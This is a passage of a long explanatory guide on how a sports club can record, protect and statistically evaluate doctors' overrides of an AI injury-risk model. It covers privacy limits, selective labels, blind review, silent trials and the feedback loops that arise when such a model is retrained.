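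The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools such as sepsis scores. A record is needed more for these tools, because nobody can judge a disagreement with a risk score without knowing what the score was.

Under the rule, developers will no longer have to support "source attributes", which are details of how a predictive tool was designed and tested, or carry out the programme's risk management for these tools. National Law Review reports that ONC acted partly because developers said most clinicians did not engage with this information. That is a fair reason to keep it off a busy doctor's screen, but a weaker reason to drop it altogether, because the person who needs to know how a particular version was tested is usually an analyst investigating a run of bad scores months later. Legal 500 points out that hospitals that want these details will increasingly have to secure them by contract.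 Clubs already had to do so, because the certification programme is for health record software.

### What the coach can see

For entry 412, the coach needs only the grey tile described earlier, with its review date and, later, the day's training limit. The physiotherapist planning the athlete's return may need to know about the fever. The sports scientist needs to know which days to leave out of the athlete's baseline, but not why.

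Even if the diagnosis field is left out, other fields can reveal the diagnosis. If illness turns a tile grey and injury turns it red, the colour reveals the category, so the club should use one "unavailable" status for every medical reason. Dates can also reveal information, since a review date three months away suggests something more serious than a cold, even if the player looks healthy. The doctor could show the coach only the next routine review date, but a coach planning a season may fairly ask whether to expect a long absence. The player and the doctor should agree on how to answer that question.

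Some disclosure is unavoidable. If a player has to stay away from teammates until Thursday, everyone will guess that he has an infection. The club can justify this disclosure because keeping him away protects other people, but it doesn't need to name the infection.

Removing names gives little protection in a squad of 25, because anyone who followed the team in November would recognise an unnamed full-back who was absent for a week. *Smart Mouthguards and Contact Sport*, a paper on the ethics of rugby's impact data, warns of the same problem even across all elite players. An analyst outside the club should therefore get only the fields the analysis needs, under a contract that forbids trying to identify anyone.

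The access log helps enforce these limits only if somebody reads it. Somebody could check it each month for medical entries opened by people outside the medical staff, and for an unusual number of views just before a contract meeting. The log won't show what a doctor tells the coach in conversation.

### Learning from the log and fearing it

A log is most useful when it includes mistakes that did no harm. If the physiotherapist notices the zeros in the striker's data at 8:45 and gets them corrected before training, nobody is hurt and the error is easily forgotten. Joyce and colleagues recommend recording such near misses because they are often more frequent than actual harm and can expose the same weakness. Duke Health, an American hospital group, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. A clinical reviewer records the cause, the severity and any harm that staff prevented, and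 managers see trends for each tool. The paper doesn't report whether this has reduced harm, but a club could copy the flag at almost no cost.

Staff won't report near misses if they expect punishment for them. A doctor who has cancelled 40 flags, two of which preceded an injury, knows that a hostile manager could read out those two in a meeting. The doctor's easiest defence is to stop cancelling flags or to cancel them without leaving a record. The Right to Override Act, the American bill described earlier, would ease this fear by restricting the sharing of override data, but the restriction could also protect a careless doctor.

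A better rule would depend on what the doctor did rather than on how the case turned out. The club could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest, recorded override within their authority, even if the player is then injured. It would still be able to act on false entries, overrides by people without authority, and a pattern of careless decisions. An outside clinician should examine any such pattern first, since a manager may not be able to tell carelessness from bad luck.

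Players have different concerns. *Smart Mouthguards and Contact Sport* suggests that clubs might use a history of head impacts when valuing a player or offering a contract, and that insurers might one day charge more or refuse cover. It presents these as risks, not as things that have happened, and notes that insurers don't currently have access to the data. Clubs and insurers could use an override log in the same way. A club might conclude from repeated "illness" entries that a player is fragile, when he may only have reported his colds more honestly than his teammates did.

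The paper suggests a moratorium on insurers' use of impact data, like those some countries have for predictive genetic tests. Within a club, the nearest equivalent is to ban the use of the log in contract talks, in writing, and remove log access from anyone who negotiates contracts. The ban should cover overrides as well as scores, because the reasons for an override reveal more about a player's health than the score does.

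Neither rule can keep the log out of court, because a club's promise to its staff doesn't bind a judge, who may order the club to hand over the entries. Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider legal protection for organisations that share safety information about AI, which shows how much fear of liability can discourage honest reporting. But a good entry is often the individual doctor's best defence. Entry 412 records what the doctor knew at 8:05, what the model recommended and why the doctor disagreed. Without it, the doctor would have to reconstruct the decision from memory, perhaps years later and after a bad outcome.

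A club and a player can have conflicting interests in how long the override log is kept. *Smart Mouthguards and Contact Sport* reports that more than 375 former rugby and football players have sued their sports' governing bodies over brain injuries. It adds that impact data could expose dangerous training under a particular coach and so create new legal duties for clubs. An override log could similarly show that a coach repeatedly asked for flagged players to train. A club might be tempted to delete such entries as soon as the law allows, while a player with a lasting injury would want them kept. One solution is to give each player a copy of their own entries when they leave, with other people's private details removed, so that the player still has the evidence if the club deletes its copy.

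## How to judge overrides from the log

Suppose the squad in the earlier example finishes a season with 220 flags in its log, and the doctor overrode 60 of them. That 27% override rate is little basis for judging whether the doctor overrides too often or too rarely. The doctor may have corrected a poor model or second-guessed a good one, or both may be sound and the threshold badly set. A rate near zero is no better a sign, because a doctor who approved every score without reading it would also have one.

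### Why the override rate is a poor guide

A high override rate sometimes results from poor alerts rather than poor judgment. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined hospital alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. It compared 382 cases with the medical records, including 182 in which the doctor had followed the alert, and found that only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The drugs were chosen because their alerts were expected to be poor, so the figure isn't typical, but pressing doctors to override fewer of these alerts would have achieved nothing useful.

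The override rate depends just as much on the threshold. If the club lowers it from 8% to 5%, the dashboard might raise another 100 flags, most of them for players the doctor can quickly see are fine. The override rate would rise even though neither the model nor the doctor had changed.

It also helps to compare the override rate with how often people's decisions differ from the model's recommendation when they haven't seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk tool's bail recommendation in about half of cases, chosen at random. Their decisions differed from the recommendation 24% of the time when they saw it and 30% of the time when they didn't. The tool therefore changed few decisions, which the 24% alone would not have shown.

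Override rates also vary with circumstances unrelated to skill. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who place homeless households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers directed more of their overrides to a service soon after people left it and freed places. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

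Pokharel and colleagues model a worker who can make only a few overrides. With one override left and two cases to come, the worker should use it on the first case only if the benefit exceeds the average benefit expected from using it on the second. A club doctor who thinks the coach will tolerate three cancelled sessions a month may likewise save them for serious cases. The doctor's low override rate would then reflect how many cancellations the doctor thinks the coach will accept.

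A change in the rate is still worth investigating. If overrides jump from 27% of flags to 60% in a month, something has probably happened to the data, the model, the threshold or the staff, and the logged reasons should help show which.

### Good decisions with bad results

Suppose the doctor examines a winger the model has flagged, finds no pain and full strength in both legs, records this and lets him train. He tears a hamstring that afternoon. The next day the doctor gives in to the coach and clears a limping striker without examining her, and she finishes the match without further injury. A review based on results would criticise the first decision and overlook the second.

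Some players will get hurt even when the decision to clear them was correct. If a doctor correctly clears 60 players who each have a 4% risk, two or three of them will get hurt on average, and the chance that none will is less than one in ten. A reviewer should therefore judge a single override by what the doctor knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

Results become useful when there are many of them. Suppose the doctor often overrides flags because a player "moved freely in the warm-up". If those players get hurt as often as other flagged players who train, moving freely in the warm-up is not a good reason to override, even if a reviewer might have approved each decision.

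### What resting a player hides

Anyone who tries to learn from results faces the problem of selective labels, which is that acting on a score hides what would have happened without the action. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem in lending. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if the loan officer approves the application, so nobody learns whether a refusal was a mistake.

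Suppose a club's dashboard flags a midfielder on Monday, the doctor rests her, and she is fit on Sunday. The rest may have prevented a muscle tear, or she may never have been at risk and missed the week unnecessarily. The log looks the same in both cases. If the doctor had let her train, the club would have learned whether she got hurt, but she would have been exposed to any risk of injury.

Over the whole season, the doctor overrode 60 flags and those players trained. Four of them (6.7%) got hurt. The club rested the players with the other 160 flags, and suppose none of them got hurt. This difference wouldn't show that the doctor was wrong to override, because a resting player is unlikely to strain a hamstring whether or not he needed the rest.

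The log alone is consistent with a wide range of injury rates. If none of the 160 would have been injured in training, the rate for all 220 flags would have been 4 in 220, or 1.8%. If all 160 would have been injured, the rate would have been 164 in 220, or 75%. Both extremes are implausible, but the club needs other evidence or an assumption to rule them out.

Upward overrides are harder to check than downward ones, because when staff rest a player with a green tile, they can't find out whether the player would have been injured by playing.

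### What 60 overrides can show

In the earlier example, where everyone trained as usual, 12.7% of flagged players got hurt. At that rate, if the doctor had picked 60 flags to override at random, about 7.6 injuries would have followed. Only four followed the doctor's actual 60 overrides, which looks like skill.

The number is too small to be sure. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p among n cases, known as Wilson's interval, is

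[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 4 injuries in 60 overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 15.9%. That includes 12.7%, the rate expected if the doctor had picked flags at random, so one squad's season isn't enough evidence that the doctor chose well. Random picks would lead to four or fewer injuries about 11% of the time.

If the next season brought exactly the same figures, the combined interval would end at 12.6%, just below the 12.7% expected from random choice. The club couldn't count on that, since results vary from year to year. If the true injury rate after overrides is 6.7%, the club needs about 200 overrides for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 12.7%. At the current pace of overrides, that would take more than three seasons.

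Even 200 overrides could show only that the doctor picks flagged players who are safer than average, not that those players are safe enough. With a threshold of 8%, an injury rate of 6.7% would be acceptable and one of 10% would not, though both are below the flagged players' average of 12.7%. The interval from one season also includes 8%, so one season's data can't show whether the rate is below the threshold.

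The comparison also assumes that flagged players who train normally still have a 12.7% risk. If the squad has become fitter, or the club has changed its GPS units, the doctor's decisions may not be the reason for a lower injury rate after overrides.

### Blind review of cases

A club can learn more from one season by asking another clinician to review the decisions without knowing how they turned out. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is a good example to follow. It sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 of them from the prescribers who overrode warnings most often. One researcher applied written criteria to the patient's record, a physician then reviewed the case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings. Their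 agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A club could ask an outside clinician to review 20 of its doctor's overrides and 20 flags the doctor followed. For each case, the clinician would see the score, its inputs and the findings recorded before the decision, but not the doctor's name, the decision or what happened next. The clinician would write down "train", "ease" or "rest", and the club would compare the answers with the doctor's decisions. The review would include followed flags because a doctor can also go wrong by accepting a score they should have questioned.

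This method avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't use outcomes. It does assume that the log contains what the doctor knew and that the reviewer's standards are right. For example, a doctor who felt a tight calf muscle but wrote only "calf" will look careless to the reviewer.

### Comparing lenient and strict doctors

Results are easier to interpret if a club, or group of clubs, has several doctors who differ in how readily they let flagged players train. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction for this situation, using bail judges as an example.

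Suppose two doctors each see 100 flagged players. The lenient doctor lets 80 train, and nine get hurt. The strict doctor lets 50 train, and three get hurt. The analyst starts with the lenient doctor's 80, whose results are all known, and removes the 30 with the highest risk scores. If five of the nine injuries were among those 30, the remaining 50 had four. The strict doctor's choices therefore led to one fewer injury than resting the extra 30 by score. That difference means nothing with numbers this small, but the calculation works the same way for thousands of cases.

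The method assumes that the two doctors saw similar players. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that the bail research relied on courts assigning judges almost at random. A club could come close to this with a rota that decides who reviews the flags each morning, but not if the senior doctor takes all the difficult hamstring cases. The comparison also partly reflects the lenient doctor's judgment, because that doctor had already removed 20 players.

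Analysts sometimes avoid the need for several doctors by assuming that rested players would have fared like trained players with the same recorded data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under an assumption of this kind and the condition that some people of every recorded type go untreated. The assumption is unsuitable for judging overrides because it is false if the doctor overrides well. A doctor overrides a flag because of something the data don't contain, so when the doctor's judgment is good, the players who train are safer than rested players with the same data.

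### Randomising who sees the score

The Dane County experiment used randomization to deal with the missing results. A club could do something similar by showing the doctor the model's scores only in randomly chosen weeks. Suppose there are 500 player-weeks with scores and 500 without, and N of the players in each group would get hurt if everyone trained.

| | Doctor sees the scores | Doctor doesn't see them |
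|---|---|---|
| Player-weeks | 500 | 500 |
| Players the doctor rests | 60 | 40 |
| Players who train and get hurt | 15 | 18 |
| Injuries that rest prevents | N − 15 | N − 18 |
| Players who rest needlessly | 60 − (N − 15) = 75 − N | 40 − (N − 18) = 58 − N |

N is unknown, so the number of players who rested needlessly in each group is also unknown. But the weeks were assigned to the groups at random, so N is about the same in both and cancels when the analyst subtracts one column from the other. In this example, the weeks with visible scores had three fewer injuries and 17 more needless rests. At a 10% threshold, the club will rest nine players needlessly to protect one, so it would accept up to 27 needless rests to prevent three injuries. The result therefore favors showing the scores, but it could easily be due to chance.

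The calculation assumes that rest prevents the injury and that the score affects players only through the doctor's decision. The second assumption would fail if players saw their own amber tiles and ran less hard. D'Amour adds the condition that a decision about one person doesn't change another's result. That condition might fail in a squad, because a rested winger's replacement plays more minutes and may get injured as a result.

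In Dane County, seeing the tool's recommendation did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent offences, largely because it would have recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that most bail judges in a large city did worse than an algorithm. That study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks people. The Dane County study tested the actual recommendations, which also depend on the threshold. A tool that ranks people well but has too low a threshold could therefore do better than judges at matched release rates, yet make worse recommendations overall.

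A club that won't hide scores at random can compare players just above and just below the threshold. Players scored at 7.9% and 8.1% have almost the same risk, but only the second gets a flag, so a difference in injury rates between the two groups suggests how much the flag and the staff's response changed the risk. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports stable results in simulations with 3,000 patients. A squad supplies 1,000 player-weeks a season, but they come from only 25 people, and few of those weeks have scores near the threshold. The comparison would also fail if staff changed the inputs to move players across the threshold.

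### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores people in real time but nobody who makes decisions sees the scores. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when researchers tested it on new patients in the trial. They found that the patients' ages, the share with the left or right kidney affected and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91.

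A club that runs a new injury model for a season without showing staff its flags can count the flags and the injuries that follow them. It can also measure how often the doctor disagrees with the model without having seen its flags, which gives a baseline for the override rate. Selective labels remain a problem because staff will still rest some players for their own reasons, but the model's flags won't have influenced who rested.

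Silent trials vary a lot in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines for running one. Most of the trials reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the patients. To make that check, a club needs someone to confirm each injury and record whether the player trained as planned.

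### Pooling overrides across clubs

Four clubs with 60 overrides each in a season would together have 240, above the figure of 200. American radiologists already pool results this way. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry run by the American College of Radiology that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools and sends each hospital its own results. Trends can show up in the registry sooner than in a single hospital's data.

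Pooling assumes that "injury", "override" and "flag" mean the same thing at every club. The analyst should also compare each club's overrides with the flagged players at that club before combining the results. Otherwise, differences in injury rates between clubs, caused for example by a hard artificial pitch, will look like differences in the doctors' judgment.

### Testing whether the doctor knows something extra

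A doctor can be less accurate than a score and still know things it doesn't capture. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this and tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard score for these patients adds up points for facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all the patients later needed urgent treatment, died or returned to hospital after discharge. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time and caught 99% of these serious cases. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of them.

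The test compares pairs of patients whose nine recorded facts are identical, rather than measuring overall accuracy. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, but would have done so in only about half if they had known nothing beyond the nine facts. No model restricted to those facts could have told the two patients apart. The doctors may have asked about something the score leaves out, such as blood-thinning drugs.

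The test assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That was roughly true in this hospital system, where a different specialist usually decided on treatment and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. It is false in a club, because players who are rested can't get hurt in training. If the doctor rests one of two players with identical data and the other gets hurt in training, the test counts this as resting the wrong player. Nearly every informative pair would therefore count against the doctor, however good the doctor's judgment was.

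A club could avoid this by testing predictions that lead to no action. Each morning the doctor would rank by injury risk the players who everyone agrees should train, and the analyst would later check whether those ranked riskier got hurt more often than others with similar scores. But the squad in the example had only 12 injuries among unflagged players all season, so this test too would need data from several clubs.

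In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah looked for the cases in which human judgement adds most. They sort cases into groups so that, within each group, no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than giving everyone the same score would. Suppose an injury model gives 100 players in one such group a risk of about 10%. If the doctor is worried about 50 of them, and 16% of those 50 get hurt compared with 4% of the others, the doctor's opinion improves on any model of that type within the group. In finding collapsed lung tissue in X-rays, people did not beat the models on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and Alur and colleagues could identify those patients in advance. With enough pooled data, clubs might use the same method to decide which flagged players most need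 a doctor's time.

### When the same reason keeps appearing

Reasons in the log can be useful long before there are enough injuries to test anything. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), physicians reviewed a model's predictions every week and wrote a comment on each. If the model predicted that a patient would soon go home and the physician disagreed, the physician noted what was keeping the patient in hospital. The analysts then tried to account for that reason in the model, for instance by adding a variable for recent change in a measurement or by filling in missing data more sensibly.

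A club's response should depend on how common the fact behind the overrides is and how easily staff can record it. If the doctor overrides 15 flags in a season because players slept badly on long journeys, the club can add travel time to the inputs. If only three players return from knee surgery in a season, the model has too few cases to learn from, and the club should write a standing exception that suspends their scores until a set stage of rehabilitation.

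Repeated reasons can also show that the model isn't worth keeping. If half of all overrides cite missing or wrong data and the supplier can't fix it, staff have to keep correcting the dashboard themselves. The club should also consider withdrawing the model if flagged players who train get hurt no more often than unflagged ones. In the worked season, the model provisionally passes this check. Of the players with overridden flags, 6.7% got hurt, compared with 1.5% of unflagged players, even though the doctor had presumably chosen the safer flagged players to train.

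### How retraining can teach a model the wrong lesson

Easing training for flagged players also distorts the data that a supplier uses to improve the model. Suppose the club eases training after all 220 flags, and this prevents three-quarters of the 28 injuries that would have followed. The remaining seven injuries follow 3.2% of flags, instead of 12.7%. The share of all injuries that follow a flag falls from 70% (28 of 40) to 37% (7 of 19). The model now appears to overestimate risk and miss most injuries, although it works as well as before and has helped prevent 21 injuries. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect in models that predict dangerously low blood pressure.

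If the supplier refits the model to this season's data, it will give players with these warning signs a risk of about 3%. That is below the 8% threshold, so the model will stop flagging them. They will train normally next season, and the 28 injuries will return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) works through a similar yearly cycle, in which family doctors receive risk scores in January and act on them, and analysts train a new model on the results in December.

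A model might also make the opposite error and wrongly rate a player as fragile, so the club keeps resting him, he loses fitness, and he gets hurt in his first full match. The prediction then looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients, and that a fall in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients (measured by AUC) may mean that it is helping. A club therefore shouldn't keep or drop a model based on its AUC alone.

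The minimum safeguard is to give the supplier the "action taken" field from the log, so that it can distinguish a player who trained and stayed fit from one who rested. The supplier could then fit the model only to players who trained as planned. This would remove the direct effect of rest but leave a less obvious bias, because the doctor let the players at lower risk train.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, set out when an analyst can monitor a model using only the people whom staff left untreated. The analyst should check the model's calibration among those people rather than an overall measure such as AUC. The check is valid if, among people with the same score and other recorded facts, treatment was unrelated to underlying risk. As with exact estimates, a doctor who overrides well breaks this condition, because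 the doctor's decisions depend on differences in risk that the score and recorded facts miss.

Feng and colleagues' alternative condition suits a club better. The doctor may let safer players train, as long as the effect on the injury rate stays the same over time. Suppose that in autumn, players scored at 10% who train get hurt 7% of the time, because the doctor holds back the riskier ones. If the figure rises to 11% in spring and the doctor has chosen players in the same way throughout, the model is probably out of date. If a new doctor took over in January, the comparison would be useless.

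A club can still update its model despite these difficulties. When Feng and colleagues monitored a tool for predicting nausea after surgery, a fixed version set off an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. They advise using separate data to update a model and to monitor it. A club can also keep the data from its silent season as a reference, and reject any new version that rates the players who got hurt that season as safe.

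### A review routine for a club

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide which results will trigger action before they start using a tool, and to name the people responsible. They also recommend oversight by a group that overlaps as little as possible with the staff who run the tool. A club could adapt that advice as follows. The numbers are starting points for the example squad, which has five or six flags a week and six or seven overrides a month.

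| When | What to check | Who checks it | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Missing data, overdue suspensions, and overrides that reached the coach too late | Sports scientist, with the doctor | Any of these: fix it the same day. Eleven or more flags: check the devices before anyone uses the scores |
| Monthly | Reasons for overrides, upward and downward separately | Doctor, physiotherapist and sports scientist | The same reason three times: consider a new input or a standing exception |
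| Monthly | Override rate, alongside squad availability and fixtures | The same group | Twice or half the usual rate: look for a cause. No overrides for two months: plant some errors in old score sheets and see if the doctor finds them |
| Yearly | Blind review of 20 overrides and 20 followed flags | A clinician from outside the club | Disagreement in more than five cases of either kind: discuss them, then tighten the grounds or change the training |
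| Yearly | Injuries by score among players who trained as planned | An analyst outside the performance staff | Flagged players no more likely to get hurt than unflagged ones over two seasons: withdraw the model |
| Yearly, and before any new version | Threshold, standing exceptions and the supplier's changes | Club management, the doctor and a players' representative | An exception nobody can still justify: end it. A new version that fails on the silent season's data: keep the old one |

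Eleven flags is twice the usual number. If players' flags were independent of one another, a count this high would happen by chance about once in two seasons, so the check won't waste much time. A heavy week of training could also cause the high count, in which case the scores may be right.

The club will also want to review an override when a serious injury follows. The reviewer should look at it together with two or three similar overrides that ended well, without knowing which one preceded the injury. If the reviewer finds the same weakness in all of them, the club would need to fix it even if nobody had been hurt. If the override that preceded the injury looks as sound as the others, the injury is no reason to change the rules.

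Nobody has tested a routine like this in sport, and hospitals offer few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do these things. A small club could start with the weekly checks and the blind review, which need no statistics and can reveal problems in the first season.

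Staff also need a plan for mornings when the model is off, or they will be reluctant to suspend it. The plan can be as short as having the physiotherapist ask every player about pain and illness, examine anyone with a recent injury, and tell the coach by nine o'clock who can train.
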